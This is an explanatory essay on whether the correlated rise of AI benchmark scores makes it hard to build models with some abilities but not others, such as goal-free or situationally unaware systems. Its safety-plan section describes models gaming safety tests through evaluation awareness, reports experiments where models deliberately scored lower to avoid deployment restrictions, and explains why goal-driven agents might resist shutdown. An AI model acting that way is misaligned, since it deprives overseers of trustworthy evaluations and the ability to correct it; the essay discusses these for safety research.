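# Implications of a general capability factor for plans to build AI with some abilities and not others

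## Safety plans that need some AI abilities without others

AI models that do well on one kind of test, such as mathematics, tend to do well on others, such as law, programming and reading comprehension. Statisticians can therefore summarize much of the difference between models with a single number for each, called the *general capability factor*, computed from its scores on many tests. This matters for AI safety because several proposals for reducing the danger from advanced AI rely on systems that are very able in some respects and weak or entirely lacking in others. If abilities rise together, such systems may be hard or impossible to build.

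### How a language model gets its abilities

Most of these systems are language models, programs that take in and produce text. Developers build them in stages. In *pretraining*, a neural network (a large web of simple numerical units with adjustable connections) works through an enormous body of writing and predicts, at each point, what comes next. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the connections slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Chemistry textbooks, court judgments and articles about language models all go into the same network, and nobody chooses the resulting abilities one by one.

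A pretrained model continues text, and developers train it further to make it useful. In *instruction tuning*, they train it on requests paired with good responses. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own outputs, each output earns a numerical reward, and the algorithm makes the kinds of output that earn high rewards more likely. The reward can be based on which answers people prefer or on an automatic check, such as whether a program runs.

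Researchers use *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure what a model can do and compare it with others. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists other uses, including tracking progress and estimating risks. A benchmark score measures how well a model does the tasks it is set, and gives much less information about how it behaves the rest of the time.

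### From the order of technologies to the order of abilities

*Differential capability development* means deliberately advancing some AI abilities ahead of others, or holding some back, to lower risk. It descends from the broader idea of "differential technological development", which Bostrom (2002) proposed in *Existential Risks*. He argued that nobody can reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential, but that societies have some influence over the order in which technologies arrive. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that would mean developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors ahead of biological weapons.

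Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon applied the idea to AI. According to the LessWrong article *Differential intellectual progress*, they wanted AI safety work to outpace AI capability work. Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) restated the general principle for innovation policy in *Differential technology development*. In *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, the research organisation Forethought applied the principle to the abilities of AI systems themselves, sorting them into those to limit, those to permit and those to encourage.

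It is hard to sort technologies into those to speed up and those to delay. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points out that Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to speed up included superintelligence, partly because it might help against the risks of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would include it now. Delaying is also harder to arrange. *AI tools for existential security* explains that one group can often speed up a helpful application alone, while delaying a dangerous ability may take general agreement.

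Abilities are harder to separate than technologies. A vaccine and a weaponised pathogen come from different projects, so a funder can pay for the vaccine without funding the pathogen. But a language model's abilities come from the same training and share the same network. Developing one without another requires a *dissociation*, in which one ability reaches a high level while the other stays low.

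### Ability and disposition

An *ability* is something a system can do, and a *disposition* is something it tends to do. (Much of the literature calls these "capability" and "propensity".) *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours people of a certain age or gender. Its allocations are unfair or inefficient, although it is able to produce the best ones.

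They also give the difference a mathematical form. Standard test theory treats the probability that a system of ability *θ* succeeds at a task of difficulty *b* as

P(success) = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1, and *a* sets its steepness. More ability never lowers the chance of success. For a disposition, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

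P(success) ∝ σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*₁)) · σ(*a*(*b*₂ − *θ*)).

Here *θ* is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when *θ* is between the lower limit *b*₁ and the upper limit *b*₂. Risk aversion is an example, because a system with too little of it and a system with too much will both turn down a sensible bet. In experiments, the team shifted the dispositions of existing models in either direction by changing the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, without changing the network. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) have since published scales for 28 dispositions, including altruism, cooperativeness and the need for power, in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*.

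An AI system is usually dangerous only if it has both the ability to do harm and a tendency to use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that an AI system could escape human control only if it had sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them in that way, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise treats assessing dangerous abilities and assessing the tendency to use them as separate tasks, and considers the science of both immature.

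### The traits that the plans single out

*Agency* is the selection of actions for their expected effect on the world in pursuit of a goal. A program that trades shares to increase a portfolio's value has some agency, while one that only estimates tomorrow's chance of rain has none. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the range of actions open to the system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. The term "agency" covers both abilities and dispositions. Skill at planning is an ability, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists "agentic capabilities" among the abilities relevant to loss of control. A system's tendency to pursue goals of its own when nobody has given it any is a disposition.

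*Long-horizon ability* is the ability to complete tasks that need many dependent steps over a long time, such as writing, testing and repairing a large piece of software. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures it by how long the same tasks take people. Most tasks in its original measure took human contractors eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* explains that much longer ones became necessary as models improved.

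A model has *situational awareness* if it knows that it is a model, knows its circumstances, and can use that knowledge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a simple test, which is to tell the model to respond in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. A model can have general knowledge about AI without being situationally aware. Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, compare such a model to a Brad Pitt who has forgotten who he is and reads a newspaper story about Brad Pitt, learning facts about the actor without realizing they are about himself. One part of situational awareness is *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell a test from real use. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) likewise distinguishes a model's general knowledge of how people evaluate language models from its behaving differently when it is the one being evaluated.

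A *narrow system* is strong in one field and weak or useless outside it. For example, the best chess programs can beat every human player but cannot write a letter.

### Three kinds of plan

Some researchers want to build a highly capable system without goals. It would answer questions, estimate probabilities and propose explanations, without preferring any outcome. Scientist AI, proposed by Bengio and colleagues, is one such design. It is meant to avoid the danger of a powerful agent whose aims differ from those its makers intended. Almost any goal gives an agent reason to keep itself running and gain control over its surroundings, because both help it achieve that goal. Even a harmless-seeming task could therefore set a sufficiently able agent against the people who might switch it off. A system without goals does not have this reason to resist them, however much it knows.

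Another kind of plan aims to build a capable model that is unaware of its situation. Developers judge whether a model is safe largely by testing it, and a test is informative only if the model behaves the same way in use. Berglund and colleagues describe how this could fail. A model might know in detail how developers test models and how an unsafe one could still earn a high safety score. If it also knew that it was such a model, it could use that knowledge to earn a high score itself. Laboratory experiments reviewed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* have produced something close to this, with models scoring lower than usual on tests of ability after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. Keeping a model unaware of its situation would prevent it from distorting its test results in this way. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should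 be studied* (2025) suggests one way to do this, on the view that a model with no memory of particular past events can have only a very limited form of situational awareness.

Other plans call for a system that excels in useful fields, such as medicine or forecasting, but does not know how to make a pathogen or design a stronger AI. One danger is that people would ask the system for help with a weapon. Another is runaway progress. Forethought regards automated AI research as the most worrying ability, the one that could bring on the others too fast for anyone to respond. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the reasoning for a system that lacks dangerous knowledge. Building a biological weapon requires certain facts, so a system without them cannot do it alone. But other routes to harm, such as persuading people to help, draw on general skills, which developers may be unable to remove without damaging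 the model's reasoning as a whole.

Developers could combine these approaches or apply them only in part. Bengio and colleagues mention narrowing an agent's knowledge, restricting its actions and limiting how far ahead it can plan as partial protections. An agent that could not plan far ahead would still have goals but would lack the ability to carry out an elaborate scheme.

### The objection from the general factor

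Against all of these plans one can bring the following argument:

1. The plan needs ability A to be high and trait B to be low.
2. A and B both rise with one general factor.
3. Training can move only that factor.
4. So a system good enough at A will have B.

A developer might want an AI that can do original research in biology but doesn't notice when it is being tested. If the argument from a general capability factor is sound, a model good enough to do the research will also notice the tests.

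The LessWrong post *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* questions plans to make AI better at philosophy and conceptual reasoning for the benefit of safety research. Its author doubts that anyone can improve such a skill by itself, because being good at one kind of messy reasoning probably requires being good at messy reasoning in general. Some evidence supports this doubt. Training models on logic problems has raised their scores on unrelated mathematics benchmarks, and instructing models to "think step by step" has helped with many kinds of problems. The author says that examples of developers improving a narrow ability by a method with no use elsewhere would be evidence against this view.

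Those examples concern what happens when developers improve an ability. The plans above depend at least as much on keeping another ability weak. Even if improving A also improves B, developers could still try to withhold the material that B requires, or train B away afterwards. They would need experiments to find out whether either method works without ruining A.

The argument's weak point is premise 3, which does not follow from premise 2. A general factor summarises differences between models that developers have already built, in the ways they happened to build them. Similarly, houses in a city with large kitchens tend to have more bathrooms, and a statistician could extract a "size" factor that predicts both. An architect can still design a house with a huge kitchen and one bathroom, but few exist because few buyers want one. Tall towers, in contrast, have deep foundations because they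 cannot be built without them. The two cases look alike in a table of correlations. Establishing premise 3 would require showing that A and B are linked by a constraint of the second kind, which depends on knowing what happens when someone tries to build a model with one and not the other.

Premise 2 is also uncertain because B may be a disposition rather than an ability. The general factor comes from scores on tests where more ability means more success. Such tests don't measure whether a model has goals of its own, so a high position on the factor is not direct evidence either way. The two could still be linked, for instance if reinforcement learning on long tasks instilled the habit of pursuing goals along with the skill, but that would be a claim about a training method and would need separate evidence. Situational awareness is closer to an ability, because the question about answering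 in German has a right answer and a model can get better at such questions, although what it then does with the knowledge depends on its dispositions. Premise 2 is strongest for a system confined to useful fields, where the unwanted B is a further set of abilities of the kind that benchmarks measure.

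## How a general capability factor is measured

The method comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability was responsible. Researchers now apply the same statistics to AI models' benchmark scores.

### From a table of scores to one component

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how widely their scores spread, so the researchers *standardise* each column by subtracting its average from every score and dividing by its standard deviation. On every benchmark, a standardised score of 1 then means one standard deviation better than the average model. Next they calculate the correlation between each pair of columns, a number from −1 to 1, and arrange the results in a square grid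 called the *correlation matrix*. If every correlation is positive, the benchmarks form a *positive manifold*.

*Principal component analysis* condenses this grid. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always produce more variance. The second component is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as tests. A component's variance is its *eigenvalue*. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so with *k* tests the eigenvalues add up to *k*, and a component's share of the total variance is its eigenvalue divided by *k*.

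Suppose there are three tests, in mathematics, law and programming, and each pair correlates at 0.73. No test is special, so each gets the same weight, 1/√3 or about 0.58. The variance of the weighted sum is one third of the three variances plus the six correlations in the grid (each pair appears twice):

(3 + 6 × 0.73)/3 = 2.46.

The first component therefore explains 2.46/3, or 82%, of the variance. For *k* tests that all correlate at *r*, the same calculation gives

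share of the first component = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*.

With *r* = 0.73, the share is 86.5% for two tests, 78% for five and about 75% for 17, even though the tests are equally closely related in all three cases. Shares from test sets of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable. Real correlations are never all equal, but putting their average into the formula still gives the smallest share the first component can have.

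### Factor analysis and loadings

*Factor analysis* starts from a claim about where the scores come from. With one factor, the claim is

*xᵢ* = *λᵢf* + *eᵢ*,

where *xᵢ* is a model's standardised score on test *i*, *f* is its position on the factor, and *eᵢ* is whatever affects that test alone, such as a special skill, odd wording or mistakes in the answer key. The number *λᵢ* is the test's *loading*. In this one-factor case it equals the correlation between the test and the factor, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

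A principal component summarises all the variance in the table, including the part peculiar to each test. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that using components to represent abilities amounts to setting every *eᵢ* to zero. In the example above, factor analysis gives each test a loading of √0.73, or about 0.85, and the factor accounts for 73% of the variance however many tests there are. The component's 82% is higher because it includes some of the variance peculiar to the three tests.

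Some papers also use "loading" for a component's weights, which can mislead because the weights shrink as tests are added. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports values of 0.44 to 0.46 for five benchmarks, and these are weights. Multiplying them by the square root of the component's eigenvalue gives the benchmarks' correlations with the component, about 0.95.

When there are two or more factors, many sets of factors fit the same correlations equally well. Analysts choose among them using a procedure called rotation, usually preferring a set in which each test loads mainly on one factor. So they can describe the same scores as one large factor with a few small ones, or as several medium-sized factors that correlate with one another.

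### Deciding how many factors to keep

Even a table of random numbers has a first component, so analysts use *parallel analysis* to check whether a component is larger than chance would produce. They shuffle each column of the table separately, which destroys any relation between the tests, and recalculate the eigenvalues. After repeating this thousands of times, they keep a component only if its eigenvalue is higher than the corresponding eigenvalue in a set share of the shuffled tables, typically 95%.

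In the parallel analysis of Krakauer's table of 19 models and five tests, the first eigenvalue was 4.50, above the 95% threshold of 2.06. The second was 0.35, below its threshold of 1.48, so Krakauer kept one component. But the five eigenvalues must add up to 5. With the first at 4.50, the other four could total only 0.50, so the second could not have reached 1.48. Parallel analysis is good evidence that a first factor is real, but poor evidence against a second factor when the first is very large.

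### How large the factor is

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors described them best: comprehension, reasoning and "language modelling", the basic skill of predicting text. In one analysis, the factors matched to these three abilities explained 33%, 17% and 31% of the variance respectively. The fit was poor, as one would expect from 29 models. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, so by the formula above a first principal component would have explained at least 58% of the variance in the same scores. Describing the scores with three factors rather than one large one is therefore partly a choice.

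In one study, instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language-modelling factor (−0.50). These are only correlations across a small and varied set of models, but they suggest that a single change in training may raise one ability and lower another.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a much more general factor in a much larger sample of 591 models, using 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people's scores on mental tests. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. A first principal component would have accounted for at least 75%, but a single factor fitted badly, so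 the final model also included a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. The tests were rather alike, since three groups of knowledge questions, on subjects as different as medicine and law, correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, and no test involved spatial reasoning. Ilić and Gignac accept that this similarity may have inflated the general factor.

More recent analyses find much the same pattern. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied factor analysis to 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. Using parallel analysis, they kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every loading was above 0.76. They also gave ten models a visual puzzle test that involves completing a grid of shapes. Scores on it had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. A general factor extracted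 from the usual benchmarks may therefore not extend to tests of a different kind, though ten models are too few to be sure.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated how strongly models' rankings correlated between each pair of 17 benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two in mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a programming test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. Kearns points out that if mathematics tests correlated no better with one another than with history trivia, their scores would be no evidence of a separate mathematical ability. The gap of 0.11 between Epoch AI's same-category and different-category figures is weak evidence of separate abilities.

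Krakauer's five tests covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found that the first component explained 75.6% of the variance for six benchmarks and 4,576 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models. Even tests of creativity produce a large first component. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), it explained 81.5% of the variance across six creative domains in 83 models.

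Inverting the formula makes these component analyses comparable. The last column gives the correlation between tests that would produce the reported share if every pair of tests in the set were equally correlated.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | First component | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 0.88 |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 81.5% | 0.78 |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 | 75.6% | 0.71 |

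Haznitrama and colleagues used factor analysis to get their 75%, so it needs no such correction and corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.75. Their factor is therefore slightly stronger than the one in the Open LLM Leaderboard, although the two percentages are almost identical.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports the lowest recent figure, with the first component explaining about half the variance. Burnham analysed benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The component's weights were all positive and fairly even. Among the most heavily weighted tests, they ranged from 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark. Burnham's set of tests was more varied than the others and included tasks such as operating a computer, interpreting video and managing a simulated factory.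 A broader set would be expected to reduce the share of variance that the first component explains.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Component analysis needs a complete table of scores, but few models have been tested on the same benchmarks. Developers stop reporting old benchmarks once they become too easy, and older models are often not tested on new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index handles the missing scores with a version of *item response theory*, the branch of test theory that supplied the S-shaped curve σ in the previous section. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method, which applies the earlier formula, σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), to whole benchmarks. Here *θ* is a model's capability, *b* is a benchmark's difficulty, *a* is its slope, and the formula gives the model's expected score on that benchmark.

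A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 should score about 27%, one at 150 about 73%, and one at 170 about 95%. If some models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, which makes it possible to compare two models that have no test in common.

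Only the difference between capability and difficulty affects the prediction, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. When the index was new, an increase of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's task-length measure. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a value. Scores close to 0% or 100% give little information about a model's capability, because the curve is nearly flat there, so a wide range of capabilities would produce similar scores.

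The index assumes a single dimension and estimates each model's place on it, so it would give every model a number even if one dimension were not enough. The test of the assumption is how well those numbers reproduce the models' scores on individual benchmarks. Burnham reports a very good match for the 39 benchmarks then in the index. In Epoch AI's correlation study, the benchmarks' correlations with the index ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Some of this agreement is guaranteed because those benchmarks are also inputs to the index.

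Epoch AI also calculates separate values for fields such as mathematics and software engineering. A model might have a general value of 155 but do as well in mathematics as a typical model at 160. Highly specialised models can get low general values even if they excel in their own field, and some systems cannot be included. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go better than any person and does nothing else, could not answer any questions on most of these benchmarks. The tables used to calculate the general factor consist almost entirely of models that developers meant to be general.

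### What could inflate the figures

Models released years apart differ on nearly everything, so scores on two tests can correlate because newer models do better on both. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 5 to 15 because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's task-length benchmark, which has results for models from 2019 to 2025. Models released that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any other test.

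Krakauer removed the effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing only how far each model was above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark. All ten correlations were still positive after this correction, and the first component explained 77% of the remaining variance, down from 90% before the trend was removed. Models that score above the trend on one benchmark therefore tend to score above it on others. The 77% figure may be too low, because if general ability is what has improved over the years, removing the trend removes part of it. The 90% figure may be too high, because it counts two abilities as related even if they improved in the same years for separate reasons.

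Krakauer also analysed models from different periods separately, using four tests. The first component's share of the variance rose to 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, then fell to 80% among seven from the following months and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models are becoming more specialised as developers add long chains of reasoning and outside tools. The 64% is very weak evidence for that. In Krakauer's shuffled tables for seven models and four tests, the first component explained more than 64% of the variance one time in twenty, and chance would produce such shares more often with only four models. Krakauer calls the result descriptive because parallel analysis cannot be applied to so few models. A five-test comparison of the two middle periods is stronger evidence of a decline. The share fell from 92% to 77%, but each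 period had only seven models, so a few unusual releases could account for the change.

Missing scores are another problem. Krakauer's full table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks was more than half empty, and keeping only the models with scores on all five main tests left 19. Burnham instead filled each gap with the average score of the five most similar models, weighted by similarity. These estimates cannot show that a model is unexpectedly good or bad at a test it never took, so a table with many filled gaps may show stronger correlations than the real results would. But poor estimates also add noise, which weakens correlations, so the net effect on Burnham's figure is hard to judge.

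Developers also know the benchmarks and can train for them. If they work on every prominent test at once, scores will rise together even if the skills tested are largely unrelated. Burnham calls this the "contingent" explanation of the factor, in contrast to a "deep" one. A company may also publish only favorable results. Epoch AI reduces this risk by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, but it warns that its index can still overestimate models trained with particular benchmarks in mind.

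Larger networks do better on most tests, so a general factor might mostly reflect model size. Kearns tested this on 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 19 sets of reasoning puzzles. Subtracting the score predicted by each model's size lowered the average correlation between puzzle sets from 0.64 to 0.48. It also lowered the first eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34, or from about 62% to 49% of the variance. Size therefore explains part of the factor but leaves much of it unexplained. The correction is incomplete, however, because it uses only the number of adjustable connections in each network, and two networks of equal size can have had very different amounts of training.

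Kearns goes further and calls the dominant factor an illusory stand-in for size. A standard factor analysis produced a dominant factor with 72% of the variance that the tests shared. A second analysis, which took size into account and replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped one, produced three main factors with 41%, 36% and 14%. But when Kearns used the S-shaped relation without any information about size, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of curve therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size had almost no effect. The resulting factors were also free to correlate with one another, so a general factor could still lie behind them.

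All these analyses treat models as independent data points, but many are variants of one another. Anyone can download an open model, adjust it slightly and submit the result to a leaderboard under a new name. A thousand variants of a few original models provide much less information than a thousand independent models, and they share the originals' mix of strengths. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates until 591 were left. Less strictly filtered samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave very similar results, so duplicates do not seem to have created their factor. However, even unrelated models are trained on overlapping collections of internet text, and removing near-duplicates cannot correct for that.

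Kearns doubts that "the population of language models" is a meaningful idea, because companies release the models that did well in internal tests and the field changes quickly. Sha and Zhao show that the choice of models can reverse a correlation. Across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, scores in competition mathematics and in multi-step reasoning about stories correlated at about +0.5. In a subset of 188 better-known models, the correlation was −0.64, and it stayed negative when they allowed for model size.

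They also measured how the number of dimensions changes with strength, using the quantity

(Σ*λ*)²/Σ*λ*²,

where the *λ*s here are eigenvalues. It equals 1 if a single component explains everything and *k* if all *k* components are equally large. For six benchmarks it was 2.65 among the weakest models, 1.40 in the upper middle of the ranking and 2.52 among the strongest. Sha and Zhao suggest that the leading models came from teams with different priorities, some training for reasoning and others for knowledge or for following instructions. If the same is true of the most advanced models now, a factor calculated from all models would overstate how closely abilities go together in the systems that safety plans are about. The leaderboard closed in March 2025 and covered only open models, so it cannot settle that.

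### Structure beyond the first factor

Burnham found a weak second component in the data behind the Epoch index. It gave positive weights to tests of office work, computer use and running the simulated factory, and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". It was only borderline significant in parallel analysis, but it matches what was publicly known of Anthropic's priorities at the time, which centred on programming and agentic work. Burnham takes it as slight evidence that developers can push one group of abilities further than another. The difference is one of degree, since these Claude models were still far better at mathematics than older models.

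Krakauer looked for smaller factors by subtracting the first component and correlating what remained. Competition mathematics and graduate science were still positively correlated (0.59), as were school arithmetic and programming (0.53), while correlations between the two groups were strongly negative. Krakauer interprets the negative values as trade-offs, in which a gain in one ability comes at the expense of another, but subtracting the first component can produce negative correlations without any trade-offs. If five tests are all equally related, the subtraction leaves every pair with a correlation of −0.25. The average in Krakauer's data was −0.24, so the two clusters may be real, but the negative average would be expected even without trade-offs.

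A more ambitious approach is to give the Epoch index more than one ability to work with. In a four-axis extension from 2026, the expected score is

*g* + (1 − *g*)σ(*λ*₁*θ*₁ + *λ*₂*θ*₂ + *λ*₃*θ*₃ + *λ*₄*θ*₄ − *d*),

where the *θ*s are a model's four abilities, the *λ*s are the benchmark's loadings on them, *d* is its difficulty and *g* is the score from guessing. The resulting axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-and-answer tests. The extension places people on the same scales as models, which is one reason that a single axis fails: most people find the puzzles easy and graduate science nearly impossible, while many models show the reverse. Four axes predicted held-out scores much better than one.

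Only 6% of the cells in that table contained a score, however. Repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers assumed that human experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis and that each new model in a series tends to improve on its predecessor. The second assumption builds in some of the joint improvement that a general factor describes, so the four axes are not independent evidence of how far abilities rise together.

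## What the factor implies for separating abilities

Researchers who agree that the general capability factor is large can still disagree about whether anyone could build a model with one ability but not another, because they disagree about why scores on different tests rise together. Psychologists have argued over the same question for more than a century, since people's test scores also form a positive manifold, meaning that they are positively correlated across tests. Their theories differ on what happens to a person's other abilities when one is kept low.

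### Four explanations from the study of human intelligence

Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of *g*, the psychologists' name for general intelligence. Psychometric *g* is a statistical regularity, the large first component in a table of scores. Psychological *g* is a single mental capacity that causes the regularity. Spearman believed in such a capacity, but three later theories explain the regularity without it. None of the four theories is about suppressing abilities, so the predictions below are inferences from how each one works, not claims by its proponents.

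Spearman thought that one "mental energy" contributes to performance on every test, alongside a specific ability for each. This is the one-factor model, *xᵢ* = *λᵢf* + *eᵢ*, with *f* understood as something real. Lowering *f* would suppress ability B but also every other ability, while lowering only B's specific part, *e*, would leave the others alone. Large gaps between abilities are therefore possible even if they share a common cause. For example, a brilliant person who has never studied Hungarian cannot read a page of it. Abilities with almost no specific part, such as skill at unfamiliar puzzles, are hard to suppress separately because there is little to remove except general ability.

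Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a positive manifold can arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind contains very many small, independent processes, and each test draws on a random sample of them. Scores on two tests will correlate because the samples overlap. If every test uses a share *p* of the processes, the expected correlation between two tests is also *p*, so a correlation of 0.73 would mean that each test uses 73% of them. Disabling everything that B uses would then disable 73% of what A uses. Disabling only the processes that B uses and A does not would leave A intact, but B would keep 73% of its processes and might still work.

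Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. Better reading makes it easier to learn history, and knowing some history makes it easier to read. In a simple version with two abilities, each would reach level 1 alone, and each gains *m* units for every unit of the other:

*x*_A = 1 + *m* · *x*_B and *x*_B = 1 + *m* · *x*_A.

Both abilities then level off at 1/(1 − *m*). If the levels that people would reach without this help vary independently and by equal amounts, the correlation between the two abilities is 2*m*/(1 + *m*²), which is 0.73 when *m* is about 0.43. At that value of *m*, both abilities level off at about 1.75, but if B never develops, A stops at 1, a loss of 43%. On this theory, a developer who let both abilities grow and removed B afterwards might keep what B had contributed to A, since a network stops changing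 when its training ends.

Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, from 2016, is a more structured relative of Thomson's. Tests of all kinds draw on general processes, such as controlling attention and holding information in mind, and each kind of test also draws on processes of its own. Strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. In a simplified form,

P(success) = P(general processes suffice) × P(specific processes suffice).

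If the general and specific probabilities are both 0.9, the chance of success is 81%. Reducing the specific one to 0.05 lowers that chance to below 5% and leaves performance in other fields unchanged, whereas reducing the general one lowers performance in every field. This is encouraging for a developer who wants a model to be ignorant of virology, because virology has plenty of content of its own. But if planning is one of the general processes, making a model unable to plan would also make it worse in every field.

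A correlation of 0.73 does not determine how much of A would be lost along with B. All four theories can account for that correlation, but the loss ranges from none of A to nearly all of it, depending on the theory.

Krakauer applies the dispute to language models. The factor is closer to Spearman's if scores rise together because models share a mechanism, such as the same network design and the same task of predicting text. It is closer to a statistical summary if scores rise together because models learn from the same text or because newer models are better. Developers can also train the same network twice, once with chemistry and once without, and compare the results, which psychologists cannot do with a child.

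### Deep and contingent explanations

After Google announced Gemini 3 with a table of leading results on nineteen benchmarks, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI asked whether AI models have one underlying ability or many. In what he calls the deep world, one ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, there are many abilities, and improving each takes separate work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of the abilities.

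Burnham's evidence for the deep world comes from the early years of large language models. Researchers had built specialised programs for particular language tasks, but models trained only to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text overtook them on one task after another. If abilities were separate, training that aimed at none of these tasks should not have improved all of them.

Burnham cites the Go program AlphaGo as evidence for the contingent world, along with the "Claudiness" component, which he counts as slight evidence. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training material, including practice environments for particular industries, may be stronger evidence. If a single ability determined performance on everything, much of that money would be wasted. But he concedes that developers might buy the material even if training on it also improved performance elsewhere.

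Burnham suggests finding a benchmark for something unusual that models have not practised and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot tell what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which would make exceptions to the factor look more common than they are.

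A year later, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki described something close to the deep world. He writes that most of the techniques developers use only bring out abilities that a model acquired when it learned to predict text. Krakauer cites François Chollet's opposing argument that developers can train a model to do well on a benchmark if they have enough data, so a high score need not reflect any general ability to reason.

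Both possibilities could be partly true. Pretraining may supply a broad ability that nobody can divide up, while later training adds skills that developers train one at a time. A safety plan then depends on where the unwanted ability, B, comes from. If B is one of the skills added later, a developer can keep it low by not training it. If B comes with pretraining, the developer has to find a way to remove it.

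### What a correlation leaves open

If two benchmarks, A and B, have the typical correlation of 0.73 and scores follow a bell curve, models that are 3 standard deviations above average on A will be, on average, 0.73 × 3 = 2.19 standard deviations above average on B. Individual models will scatter around that value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.73²), or about 0.68, so only about one such model in 1,500 would be at or below average on B. With a correlation of 0.9, the proportion would be about one in three billion.

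These odds look terrible for any plan that needs A without B. But they are the odds of finding such a model among the ones that developers have built, nearly all of which were supposed to be good at everything. The plans depend on what happens when a developer sets out to build a model that lacks B. Statisticians write the two probabilities as

P(B low | A high) and P(B low | A high, do(*T*)),

where *T* is training meant to keep B low and "do" marks something that people bring about instead of merely observing. A table of benchmark scores is evidence about the probability without *T*. It says almost nothing about the probability with *T*, because hardly any of the models in the table had such training.

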